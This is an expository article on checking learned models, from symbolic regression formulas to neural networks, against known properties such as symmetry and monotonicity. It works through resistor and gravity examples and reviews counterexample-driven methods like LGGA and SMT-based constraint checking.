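# Checking learned models against known properties: from symbolic regression to neural network audits

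## Known properties, counterexamples and what an audit asks

Symbolic regression is the search for a mathematical formula that fits a set of data. A user supplies measurements, such as the combined resistance of several pairs of electrical resistors, and a fixed set of symbols, such as +, −, × and ÷. A program then searches for an expression in those symbols that closely matches the measurements. Scientists and engineers use the method when they want a readable equation as well as a prediction.

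Some systems also accept facts about the unknown formula that the user knows before the search begins. Someone who has never seen the law for two resistors in parallel can still be sure that swapping them doesn't change the total resistance, and that if one has no resistance, the pair has none either. In *Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms*, Ashok, Scott and colleagues (2020) used facts like these to reject candidate formulas and to make new data from the rejections. Because the facts are about resistors, an engineer could use them to test any kind of model fitted to the measurements, including a neural network.

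### Formulas and networks as learned functions

The classic way to search for a formula is genetic programming, which varies and selects formulas over many generations. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (2018) describes a search that starts from random trees and scores each one's fitness by how close its outputs come to the desired ones. The search then draws trees at random, favouring the fitter ones, and makes new trees from them by crossover (two trees exchange fragments) or mutation (a random new fragment replaces an old one). The new trees replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026) divides the learning task into choosing the tree's structure and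 fitting its constants.

With a neural network, the designer settles the structure in advance and training adjusts only the constants, most of which go by the name of weights. A small network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

A neural network with one hidden layer multiplies the inputs by a table of weights W₁, adds the constants b₁, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function σ (a common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and combines the results using a second set of weights and constants. A network is therefore also a formula, but it may contain from a few dozen to many billions of constants. It is easy to see that swapping r₁ and r₂ doesn't change r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the law for parallel resistors, but nobody can tell by looking at a network's constants whether swapping two inputs changes its output.

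Both kinds of model are limited by their data. *AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points. When the data are noisy, formulas with almost the same error can also behave very differently outside the measured range. Suppose that every measurement used a 2-ohm resistor in the second position. The formula r₁r₂/(r₁ + 2) then fits all of them perfectly, because it matches the true law whenever r₂ is 2. Swapping the resistors would expose the mistake, but more measurements of the same sort never would.

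### Types of known property

A known property is a fact about the target function that someone can state without knowing the function. These are the main types:

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁) | Two parallel resistors have the same total in either order |
| Zero condition | f(0, x₂) = 0 | If one parallel resistor has zero resistance, so does the pair |
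| Bound | f(x) ≤ b | A predicted life expectancy never exceeds 120 years |
| Monotonicity | if x < x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A longer delivery never costs less |
| Conservation | E(f(s)) = E(s) | The predicted next state of a frictionless pendulum has the same energy E as its present state s |

Besides swaps, symmetry includes any change of the input that alters the output in a known way. For example, the force of a spring reverses when the displacement does, so f(−x) = −f(x). Symmetry and monotonicity are called relational properties because checking them requires comparing the model's outputs on two or more inputs. A single output can violate a bound, a zero condition, or conservation in the form above, which compares an output with its own input.

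A property also needs a stated domain, because a violation outside that domain is not evidence against the model. For two resistors in parallel, the domain is nonnegative resistances with at most one equal to zero, since r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) is undefined when both are zero.

Where a property comes from affects what a violation means. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2022) lists several origins, including expert knowledge, patterns in the training data and user requirements. Physics guarantees that the order of two resistors does not affect their combined resistance, so a model that violates this is wrong. A lender may require a credit score to rise with income because it wants a model it can explain, and a model that breaks this rule fails the requirement even if its predictions are accurate. A pattern noticed in noisy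 data may not be real, so a model that violates it may not be wrong.

### The loop

Systems that use known properties during the search tend to follow the same cycle:

1. **Propose.** The search produces a candidate function that fits the data so far.
2. **Check.** A procedure tests the candidate against each known property.
3. **Find a counterexample.** If a property fails, the procedure returns an input, or a set of inputs, on which it fails.
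4. **Use it.** The counterexample goes back into the search, as a penalty or as new data, and later candidates have to cope with it.

The earlier candidate, r₁r₂/(r₁ + 2), obeys the zero condition. To check symmetry, the procedure compares f(2, 3) = 6/4 = 1.5 with f(3, 2) = 6/5 = 1.2. The two inputs together are a counterexample, and the violation size, meaning how far the outputs are from satisfying the property, is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. If the data already contain a measurement of 1.2 ohms for (3, 2), symmetry gives the correct value for (2, 3) without another measurement. The candidate no longer fits the data once that point is added.

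If the data contain neither point, symmetry requires the two outputs to agree but does not determine their value. To turn the counterexample into an ordinary data point, the user then needs a label oracle, a source that gives the correct output for any input, such as a laboratory that can take another measurement. Błądek and Krawiec avoid this need by storing the counterexample as a test with an input but no output. A later candidate passes the test if it satisfies the property at that input.

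One way to check a property is to try inputs and look for a counterexample. This is called falsification, and failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds. Verification ends with either a counterexample or a proof that the property holds for every input in a stated region. It usually relies on a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exists. The auditor gives the solver the formula "x lies in the region and f(x) breaks the property". Any x that the solver finds is a counterexample, and a proof that no such x exists is a proof of the property. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can handle formulas that contain arithmetic.

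A solver of this kind needs white-box access, which shows the formula or the network's weights. Black-box access shows only the outputs for chosen inputs. Even with white-box access, a solver may not support the operations a model uses. Błądek and Krawiec could prove properties of their own formulas, but some of the standard models they compared them with involve operations, such as logarithms, that their solver's logic did not support. They instead checked the standard models, including a neural network, on a grid of inputs, with 121 points for a function of two variables. They warn that such a check can pass a model that breaks the constraint between the points.

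### Origins in program verification and synthesis

Computer scientists developed this use of counterexamples for checking and writing programs. It comes partly from model checking, which explores the states a system can reach to see whether a property always holds. Industrial chip designs have far too many states for that, so Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, checked a simplified model that groups states together. This model allows everything the real system can do, plus some things it cannot. For the class of properties they studied, any property that holds in the simplified model also holds in the real system. A property that fails in the simplified model may still hold in the real system, because the counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it exists only because states were grouped together.

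Clarke and colleagues illustrate a spurious counterexample with a traffic light that has the states red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the simplified light can stay on "go" forever, which violates the property that it always returns to red. The real light never does this. Their method checks each counterexample against the real system. If the counterexample is genuine, the method reports it to the user and stops. If it is spurious, the method splits a merged state to eliminate the counterexample and checks again. The method found a subtle error after three such refinements in a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two conventional model checkers had been unable to verify.

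Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, used counterexamples to write programs. The programmer leaves holes in a program and supplies a specification, which may be slow but computes the right result. The task is to find hole values c such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every input x, where P is the specification and S is the program with holes. One solver searches for values that make the two agree on the few inputs collected so far. Another searches for an input on which they still disagree. That input is added to the collection, and the first solver runs again. For part of the AES encryption standard, this process took 655 iterations and filled in tables of 32,768 bits in about an hour. The method is now called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and Błądek and Krawiec describe their method as an instance of it, with genetic programming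 generating the candidates.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues had a specification that gives the correct output for every input, so it is a label oracle, which users of symbolic regression mostly lack. Auditors are closer to the position of Clarke and colleagues, who kept the chip design fixed and changed only their simplified version of it.

### Checking without correct answers

Finding a violation, unlike correcting one, doesn't require a label oracle. The check compares the model's outputs with one another or with a constant such as zero. Software testers have worked this way since Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose results are hard to confirm. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming that a path is the shortest may be impractical, but a tester can run the program again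 with the start and end points swapped. If every link works in both directions, the two lengths must match. If they differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct length. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that a tester can state the relation once and then apply it to millions of generated, unlabelled inputs.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a later review of the field, defines such a relation as a *necessary* property, one that follows logically from the target. Every correct function has the property, but so do many incorrect ones. The product r₁r₂ is symmetric and is zero when either resistance is zero, yet for resistors of 2 and 3 ohms in parallel it gives 6 instead of 1.2. A bound would catch this error, because the total can never exceed the smaller resistance. But half the true law, r₁r₂/(2(r₁ + r₂)),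 satisfies the symmetry, the zero condition, the bound and monotonicity, and it is wrong for every pair of positive resistances. Proving these properties with a solver would not reveal the error, because they do hold.

How often this matters depends on the model and the properties. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) compared relation checks with labelled answers, using test groups made up of an original input and its altered versions. In about 27% of the groups, the model's original answer was wrong and the relation check missed it. The paper suggests that a model which errs on the original often errs in a similar way on the altered text. In about another 11%, the model violated the relation although its original answer was right, which points to a mistake on the altered input that the label could not have revealed.

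A failed check is stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that the property is true. In language tasks it may not be, because a paraphrase can change the meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable. Terragni reports that when his group reviewed 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were genuine faults. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) attributes the weakness to the relations, which testers often guess or mine from data, and contrasts this with mathematical optimization, where relations can be proved valid from theory. The symmetry of parallel resistors can also be proved.

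### From training to audit

An audit checks a finished model and produces a verdict with evidence, whether or not anyone changes the model afterwards. Symbolic regression can easily discard a rejected candidate, because the search will produce thousands more. An auditor has one model, proposed by someone else, and can vary only the inputs. Access may also be more limited. A developer can hand over the weights, but an outside auditor may get only answers to queries. Those answers can still falsify a claimed property, but they don't give a solver the formula it needs.

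An auditor also has to decide when two numbers count as equal. Ashok and colleagues treat any difference above zero as a breach of symmetry, which is reasonable for a short formula. But ordinary training does nothing to make a network's f(2, 3) and f(3, 2) agree to the last decimal place, so a network would fail this test on almost every pair of inputs, and the result would be correct but useless. The auditor has to choose a tolerance, the size below which a difference does not count as a violation, and be able to defend it. A difference of 0.01 ohms is trivial in a total of 500 ohms and serious in a total of 0.02 ohms. A tolerance can also hide a large violation made up of small ones. If an auditor checks monotonicity only between neighbouring inputs and ignores any drop under 0.01, a model whose output falls by 0.009 at each of a hundred steps will pass, although its output has fallen by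 0.9 in all.

Training and auditing differ most in how they use a counterexample. Training uses it to improve the fit, while an audit reports it as a finding and records the inputs, the outputs, the property and the size of the violation. This record can show that a model is inaccurate even when nobody knows the right answer. If the true values at two inputs are equal but the model's outputs differ by 0.3, at least one output is off by 0.15 or more. A search that finds no violations needs an equally careful record, because finding none at 121 grid points is much weaker evidence than a proof over the whole region. Repairing the model is a separate job, and often harder than repairing ordinary software. Terragni notes that a failing test in ordinary software points to a place in the code, while the cause of a violation in a language model may lie somewhere in billions of weights.

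The counterexample loop was developed for settings where a search could discard candidates and a solver could analyze their formulas. In an audit, the network is fixed, and the auditor may see only its outputs and must decide how large a difference counts. What can a counterexample, or a failed search for one, establish about such a network?

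## Parallel resistors: rejecting formulas and making data from symmetry and zero conditions

Ashok and colleagues designed the logic-guided genetic algorithm (LGGA) for people who have few measurements of a quantity but already know some of its properties. LGGA extends ordinary genetic programming by scoring formulas partly on how badly they break the known properties, and by using broken properties to make new data. It tests properties only by trying inputs, whereas its predecessor, *LGML* (2020), used a solver to find counterexamples.

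### How the algorithm works

The user supplies labelled data, a set of symbols and the known properties. The instructions that Ashok wrote for the code also ask anyone adding a new equation to write its constraints, and any function that generates data from them, by hand. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a population of random formulas.
2. Score each formula by its error on the data plus a penalty for breaking the properties.
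3. Make a new generation from the better formulas by crossover and mutation.
4. Take the best formula of that generation and check each property at the points in the current dataset.
5. If the formula breaks a property, use the property to make new points from existing ones, and add them to the dataset.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop at a set number of generations or when the error is low enough.

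At the end the user has a formula and an enlarged dataset, which any other symbolic regression program can also use.

A formula that breaks a true property is certainly wrong, yet step 2 only lowers its score. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (Fox, Tran and colleagues, 2023) explains why. They searched for laws of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. One of the known properties was a zero condition, that nothing sticks at zero pressure. On one dataset, only 2.2% of the formulas from an ordinary search satisfied it. When they rejected every formula that broke any property, the search did badly, because it often has to go through formulas that break a property to get from one good formula to a better one. Penalties worked better, although the search then needed about ten times as much computation. An audit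 doesn't search for formulas, so an auditor can treat a genuine violation as a failure.

### Scoring a formula

The score, or loss, is a weighted sum of two terms:

Loss(f̂) = a · MSE(f̂) + b · TruthError(f̂)

Here f̂ is the candidate formula, and a and b are weights. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the candidate's outputs and the measured values. The truth error is

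TruthError(f̂, T, X) = (1/|T|) Σₜ maxₓ vₜ(f̂, x),

where T is the set of known properties, |T| is the number of them, X is the set of inputs in the dataset, and vₜ(f̂, x) is the violation size for property t at input x. In words, the program finds the largest violation of each property on the data and averages these over the properties.

Suppose the target is r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and the candidate is r₁ + r₂, the law for resistors in series. The zero condition requires an output of 0 at (12, 0) and at (800, 0). The candidate gives 12 and 800, so it violates the condition by 12 and 800, and only the larger violation counts. The truth error is 800 if the zero condition is the only property, and (800 + 0)/2 = 400 if the user also supplies symmetry, which r₁ + r₂ satisfies.

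The table below shows the results of testing five candidates for both properties at the inputs (2, 3), (12, 0) and (800, 0). The last column gives the squared error at (2, 3), where the true total is 1.2 ohms.

| Candidate | Largest zero-condition violation | Largest symmetry violation | Truth error | Squared error at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | 800 | 0 | 400 | 14.44 |
| 0.6r₁ | 480 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
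| r₁r₂/(r₁ + 2) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| r₁r₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.04 |
| r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula 0.6r₁ fits the measurement at (2, 3) perfectly, so only the truth error shows that it is wrong. The formula r₁r₂ has zero truth error, but it does not fit that measurement.

This score works well enough for ranking candidates on the same data, but it would make a poor audit result. The 800 in the first row is the resistance of the largest resistor in the test, and a 5,000-ohm resistor would have raised it to 5,000. A maximum over a finite set of inputs is only a lower bound on the worst violation, because adding inputs can raise it but not lower it. The score also averages over properties. If an auditor tested r₁ + r₂ against the zero condition and nine properties that it satisfies, the truth error would fall from 800 to 80, although the model would be no better. An audit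 should therefore report the largest violation of each property separately.

### Making new data without a label oracle

*Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms (Student Abstract)*, a two-page version by Ashok, Scott and colleagues that appeared in 2021, uses an unknown symmetric function whose value at (2, 3) is 4 to explain how the dataset grows. (This function is not the resistor law, which gives 1.2.) If the program finds that |f̂(2, 3) − f̂(3, 2)| > 0, the candidate f̂ breaks symmetry, and the program adds the point f(3, 2) = 4 to the data. The new point is correct even though the candidate is wrong, because the 4 comes from the original data point.

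A zero condition lets the program add data points without even using the measured value of f. Given a measurement at (12, 6), it can replace the 6 with 0 and add the point f(12, 0) = 0. Ashok and colleagues argue that such boundary points are especially useful because a function's behaviour there rules out many formulas.

Whether a property can produce a label depends on its form. A property that fixes the output at some inputs, such as the zero condition, supplies the labels for those inputs. Symmetry can only copy an existing label from one input to another. A bound or a monotonicity condition gives only an inequality, which can rule out an output but does not determine the correct one.

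The project page *The LGGA Approach* describes the generated points as "new, sound, and useful". They are sound if the property is true and the original label is right. But real measurements contain noise, and symmetry copies it to the new points. If a meter shows 1.25 ohms for (2, 3), the new point at (3, 2) is also off by 0.05 ohms, and a program that treats the two as independent measurements will give that reading too much weight. Points from the zero condition have no such error. An audit for symmetry also avoids the problem, because it uses no measurements.

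The generated points must also stay within the property's domain. For the resistor law, the user has to write the exclusion of (0, 0) into the property, because the zero condition as worded seems to include that point. A value of zero there is physically reasonable, since two perfect conductors in parallel have no resistance. But if the program added f(0, 0) = 0 to the data, the correct law would fail on that point and the wrong formula r₁r₂ would pass.

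Fox and colleagues used the property that higher pressure never reduces the amount of gas on the surface. BET, a well-known adsorption law, breaks this property because it has a discontinuity at the saturation pressure. The researchers warn that constraints that don't suit the data or the expected formula can make the search worse. An audit that used such a property would wrongly reject a correct model.

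### The experiments

Ashok and colleagues tested LGGA on 16 physics equations. With equal amounts of data, LGGA solved five and a plain genetic algorithm solved none. This shows that known properties can help a weak search succeed, but a plain genetic algorithm is a weak baseline. In *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) complain that papers in the field often compare new methods only with very basic genetic programming from nearly thirty years earlier. The two-page version of the LGGA paper leaves out the comparison with the plain genetic algorithm.

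The second experiment used LGGA to prepare data for two stronger programs, Eureqa and TuringBot. For each equation, the researchers gave a program many random data points, then reduced the number until the program could no longer find the equation within 15 minutes. They did this five times per equation, both with and without LGGA's augmentation of the data. The table gives the average minimum number of points for the twelve equations in the two-page version.

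| Equation | Eureqa, random data | Eureqa, LGGA data | TuringBot, random data | TuringBot, LGGA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors | 21 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Snell's law of refraction | 14 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Coulomb's law | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Reflectivity | not found | 200 | not found | 600 |
| Gas law | 15 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance between two points | not found | 200 | not found | 2,000 |
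| Normal distribution | not found | 190 | 800 | 300 |
| Gravitational energy | 23 | 13 | 25 | 10 |
| Centre of mass | 38 | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| Angular momentum | 48 | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Speed of sound | 55 | 23 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Precession of a magnetic moment | 40 | 15 | 25 | 18 |

Eureqa needed fewer points for nine equations and found three that it could not find from random data. TuringBot needed fewer points for seven, found two new ones and showed no change on three. The "up to" 61.9% improvement in the paper's abstract is Eureqa's resistor result, a fall from 21 points to 8. Some of the averages are imprecise. For the speed of sound, TuringBot's averages were 2,000 ± 700 and 1,300 ± 750 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

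TuringBot found the resistor law from a single data point. Very few short formulas match one point to many decimal places, so a program that tries short formulas first can succeed with almost no data if the data are exact.

Eureqa is commercial and closed-source, and La Cava and colleagues argue that experiments with it have "serious caveats" because researchers cannot control how much computation it does or tell which of its features caused a difference. The table counts the points that each program received, but Ashok and colleagues do not specify in the two-page version how many labelled points LGGA started from when it made the augmented data. A fall from 21 to 8 therefore need not mean that a laboratory could take 13 fewer measurements.

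More important for the loop, the experiment does not separate the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of the extra points. A user might do just as well by adding every swapped point and some zero points at the start, without waiting for a candidate to fail. The results are good evidence that using known properties helps, but weaker evidence that it helps to use them only when a candidate fails.

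Ashok and colleagues also tried to include AI Feynman 2.0, but could not get it to finish. This was unfortunate, because that program finds symmetries by itself. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on the data and then run numerical tests on it, for instance to see whether two inputs affect the output only through their sum or product. If so, the program replaces them with one variable and solves the simpler problem. It found a law for the voltage across four parallel resistors, although no one had specified that their order is irrelevant.

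La Cava and colleagues did get AI Feynman 2.0 to run. They allowed it eight hours per run, and on noise-free physics equations it found the exact formula 53% of the time, nearly twice as often as the next best of the 14 methods they tested. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues also examined a neural network for structure in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (August 2026), and recovered all 120 noise-free equations of the AI Feynman benchmark. They needed a special kind of network because ordinary ones were so inaccurate that the search produced false structures and missed real ones. A network that breaks a symmetry of its data hinders symbolic regression, but an auditor would want to report the break.

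So on clean data, a program no longer needs a user's list of properties to find formulas like these. Known properties should help most where measurements are few and noisy. The method in *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) solves 74.1% of the physics equations in a similar benchmark without noise, but only 0.9% when the noise is a thousandth of the typical size of the output. The way the benchmark data were generated may also make the methods look better than they are. *Call for Action* (2025) repeats a criticism that uniform sampling from standardised ranges does not represent the original physical phenomena.

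### Checking beyond the data

LGGA checks properties only at points in the dataset, and all its new points are transformations of old ones. Suppose again that every measurement used a 2-ohm resistor in the second position, and consider the candidate

r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) + 0.01r₁²r₂(r₁ − 2)(r₂ − 2).

The extra term is zero whenever either resistance is 0 or 2 ohms. The candidate therefore fits every measurement, every swapped copy and every point from the zero condition, so it passes every check at those points. Yet it is far from symmetric elsewhere, giving 3.225 ohms for (3, 5) and 4.125 ohms for (5, 3). A symbolic regression program would probably still return the true law, since such programs usually penalise long formulas. Ordinary network training does not favour short formulas in this way, so a network could easily behave like this candidate. An auditor can detect the asymmetry by querying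 points outside the training data, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3).

Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020), in *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, used the same resistor law but also checked formulas at points outside the data. Their program had ten noisy measurements and three properties: the law is symmetric, the total never exceeds either resistance, and two equal resistors have half the resistance of one. It checked these properties at 60 random points from the whole input range and added more points during the search. The range began at 0.0001 ohms, which excluded the undefined point (0, 0). They counted a formula as acceptable if it stayed close to the true law at all 40,000 points of a grid.

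Without the properties, none of 50 runs produced an acceptable formula. With them, the better of two versions of the method succeeded in 16. The formulas from the first group still fit the training data closely, with a median squared error of 0.0036. The true law's error on such data was between 0.11 and 0.15 because the measurements were noisy. The wrong formulas had fitted the noise, so an auditor who relied on the fit would have preferred them to the true law.

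None of the 16 acceptable formulas satisfied the properties exactly, so an auditor with zero tolerance would have rejected them along with the useless formulas from the other runs. Kubalík and colleagues also point out that a formula can pass at every sampled point and still break a property elsewhere. They suggest adding test points near those where the current formulas do poorly, and they cite Błądek and Krawiec's observation that counterexamples improve the search more than random points do. The same strategy could help an auditor find violations.

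### Choosing properties with the answer in hand

Ashok and colleagues chose properties for equations they already knew. A scientist looking for an unknown law might know fewer properties, or believe some that are false, so the gains in the experiments are probably larger than that scientist would see. This matters less in an audit, where the auditor can legitimately use the right answer to devise tests. But the auditor should choose the properties before looking at the model's outputs, because otherwise that choice could decide the verdict.

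A good list is also harder to write than it seems. The rule about equal resistors is a useful addition, and *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* (2025) still uses the same three properties as Kubalík and colleagues to test a newer method. The rule catches half the true law, r₁r₂/(2(r₁ + r₂)), which satisfies all the other properties. But consider a network with two hidden units,

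f(r₁, r₂) = ½σ(r₁) − ½σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is always half the smaller resistance. This network is symmetric, gives zero when either resistance is zero, never exceeds either resistance, never falls when a resistance rises, and gives half of r for two resistors of r ohms. It passes all five properties at every input in the domain. Yet for resistors of 10 and 1,000 ohms it gives 5 ohms, and the correct total is about 9.9.

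One measurement would reveal the error, and so would another property from basic physics. If one resistance is much larger than the other, almost all the current flows through the smaller one, so the total should be close to the smaller value. At (10, 1,000,000) the network should give about 10, but it still gives 5.

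## Gravity and other laws: proving that a formula obeys its constraints

LGGA and the method of Kubalík and colleagues check formulas only at chosen points. In *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, Błądek and Krawiec (2019) instead gave promising formulas to an SMT solver, which can prove that a property holds for every input. They called this counterexample-driven symbolic regression. In their 2022 journal paper, they refined it and compared it with standard machine-learning methods, including a neural network.

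### From a property to a solver query

In the slides for a 2019 talk, Błądek and Krawiec introduce the method with a physicist who wants a formula for the gravitational force between two bodies. She has measured the force for a few masses m₁ and m₂ at a few distances r, but she doesn't know the law,

f(m₁, m₂, r) = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. She does know from other physics that swapping the masses doesn't change the force, that the force is never negative, and that increasing either mass increases it.

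To check symmetry, the program asks the solver for an exception:

Are there m₁, m₂, r > 0 such that f(m₁, m₂, r) ≠ f(m₂, m₁, r)?

To check whether a candidate formula for gravitational force is symmetric in the two masses, a solver searches for positive masses and a distance at which swapping the masses changes the force. For the candidate Gm₁²/r², it needs values for which Gm₁²/r² ≠ Gm₂²/r², such as m₁ = 1, m₂ = 2, r = 1, so this candidate fails. For the true law, the condition becomes Gm₁m₂/r² ≠ Gm₂m₁/r², which no values satisfy. By showing this, the solver proves that the formula is symmetric for all positive masses and distances, including those that nobody has measured.

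Monotonicity compares the force at m₁ with the force at any larger mass m₁′, so its query has an extra unknown. The solver looks for m₁′ > m₁ such that f(m₁′, m₂, r) ≤ f(m₁, m₂, r), and a counterexample includes both m₁ and m₁′.

The solver, Z3, handles formulas made from +, −, × and ÷, so the search uses only those operations. Kubalík and colleagues point out that some solvers can handle functions such as sine and logarithm, but these solvers are slow on larger formulas and work to a chosen precision, so they can accept a formula that breaks a constraint or reject one that obeys it. Solvers can also work on the weights of a neural network, though a network is usually a much longer formula than any discussed here.

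### Counterexamples without labels

Błądek and Krawiec call a counterexample stored without an output an "incomplete test". For example, if the property is f(x) > 2x and the counterexample is x = 4, any output above 8 passes. The solver runs these tests on later candidates, and the program records 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024), in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, use the same idea to write software from examples, without formal constraints. Their counterexamples are training cases that a program gets wrong, so the correct outputs are already known.

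For symmetry, a single stored input is enough to repeat the test, because swapping its masses gives the other input. A monotonicity test can store both masses, or store one and let the solver choose the second, and this can change the result. Suppose that one candidate's force falls when m₁ goes from 5 to 8, and that a later candidate is proportional to m₁(20 − m₁). Between those two masses, m₁(20 − m₁) rises from 75 to 96, so the later candidate passes if the test stores both. But it falls to 64 at m₁ = 16, so the candidate fails if the test stores only the 5 and the solver chooses the second mass again. Błądek and Krawiec do not specify in either paper which test the program uses. An audit report should give both points, so that anyone with black-box access can confirm the violation with two queries.

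### How the tests guide the search

Solver calls are slow, so the solver fully checks a candidate only after it passes a set share of the existing tests. In the journal version, a candidate passes a test on a measurement if its output is within 5% of the measured value. Requiring a candidate to pass all the tests, instead of 75% of them, gave more accurate formulas and made little difference to how many constraints they satisfied.

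The program also has to weigh errors on the measurements against failures on the incomplete tests. The simplest version adds up the squared errors and counts each failed incomplete test as 1, so the balance depends on the size of the outputs. One of the gravity measurements is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so a candidate that outputs zero there has a squared error of about 10⁻²¹, which is negligible beside a failed test. If the outputs were in the thousands, the failed test would be negligible instead.

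Lexicase selection avoids this sum by applying the tests one at a time in random order. On an incomplete test, it drops every candidate that fails, unless they all fail. On a measurement, it drops the candidates with unusually large errors. When one candidate remains, that candidate becomes a parent for the next generation.

Błądek and Krawiec also tried adding each whole property as a test, which requires the solver to check it for every candidate. Their problems have at most seven properties and usually 300 training examples, so lexicase would seldom draw a property early. To make this more likely, they gave properties extra weight. With nine measurements and one property, a weight of three raises the chance of drawing the property first from 1 in 10 to 3 in 12.

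### Results from a few noisy measurements

The 2019 experiments used the law of gravity and the laws for two and three parallel resistors, with only three, five or ten noisy measurements. A run succeeded if its formula fitted the measurements closely enough and had all the required properties. Under the looser of two error thresholds, the variant that tests whole properties succeeded in about 27% of runs, the basic method in 17% and ordinary genetic programming in about 3%. Under the tighter threshold, no method averaged more than 6%.

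Fitting the data was harder than satisfying the constraints. Across both thresholds, the whole-property variant produced a formula with all the required properties in 73% of runs, but only 15% of all runs also met the error threshold.

When Błądek and Krawiec inspected the successful gravity formulas, they found that about half were the constant 0. Zero is symmetric and never negative, so the proofs were correct. Requiring the force to increase with mass ruled it out. The zeros should also have failed the paper's error threshold, because a constant's mean squared error is at least the variance of the measurements, and even the looser threshold is a hundredth of that variance. Błądek and Krawiec do not explain why the zeros passed. An auditor can check whether a list of properties is too weak by first testing it on a few trivial models, such as a constant.

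### Accuracy and constraints in standard models

The journal paper adds well-known test functions from the symbolic regression literature and a real dataset on computer performance. For each problem with a known formula, Błądek and Krawiec generated 500 examples and split them randomly into 300 for training, 75 for validation and 125 for testing. They used both clean data and data with 1% noise in the inputs and outputs. They counted a run as a success if its formula satisfied every constraint, regardless of accuracy.

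The variant that best satisfied the constraints used whole-property tests, lexicase and a property weight of five. Its average success rate was 42%, higher than that of any standard method. The basic method with lexicase produced significantly more accurate formulas but satisfied significantly fewer constraints.

In the basic method, the solver took about 10% of the running time, or 30% when candidates had to pass only 75% of the tests before a full check. With whole-property tests, its share rose to about 90% under ordinary selection but was about 30% under lexicase, because lexicase itself takes so much time.

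The result most relevant to an audit is that of the neural network, a multilayer perceptron. Among the standard methods, it had the second-best accuracy on the test data but satisfied the smallest share of the constraints. Its test error alone would not have revealed this. But the paper does not state how large a difference counted as a violation when a standard model was checked, so some of the network's violations may have been too small to matter.

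The most accurate standard method was kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training points. Random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on the constraints. On average, both satisfied a larger share of the constraints than the new method did, although neither uses the constraints in training. Błądek and Krawiec found that this was due to the mix of constraints. The standard methods did better on symmetry and bounds, while the new method did better on monotonicity and on equality constraints, such as f(0, 0) = 0. The problems contained 34 symmetry and bound constraints but only 12 monotonicity and equality constraints.

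The mix of constraints can change which model scores higher. In a made-up example, model A satisfies 90% of the symmetry and bound constraints and 30% of the rest, while model B satisfies 60% and 80%. With 34 symmetry and bound constraints and 12 others, A satisfies 74% overall and B 65%. With equal numbers of each, A would satisfy 60% and B 70%. The overall share depends partly on which properties were easy to think of, so an audit report should list the results by property.

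The share also doesn't show whether a model satisfies all the constraints at once. On each problem, a standard method satisfied all of them either in every run or in none. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge*, Błądek (2022) notes that the best standard methods satisfy more constraints on average, but the new method satisfies all of them together clearly more often.

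Satisfying all the constraints doesn't make a model accurate, either. The three constraints for the computer dataset were that the performance score is never negative, and that it never falls when the processor's cycle gets shorter or its cache gets larger. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, satisfied all three but badly overfitted, with a median squared error of 96 on the training data and 2,300 on the test data.

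### What the guarantee covers

The solver's guarantee applies only to formulas that have passed its check. In the journal version, a run stops when the validation error has not improved for 25 generations, and the program returns the formula with the lowest error, even if it breaks a constraint. The best variant had an average success rate of 42%, so it returned such a formula more often than not.

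The 42% comes from checks at randomly sampled inputs rather than from proofs, because Błądek and Krawiec wanted to check every model in that comparison the same way. They report that sampled checks and proofs seldom disagreed for their own formulas, but those formulas are short and use only four operations. A large network can more easily violate a constraint at inputs between the samples.

### Cheaper checks

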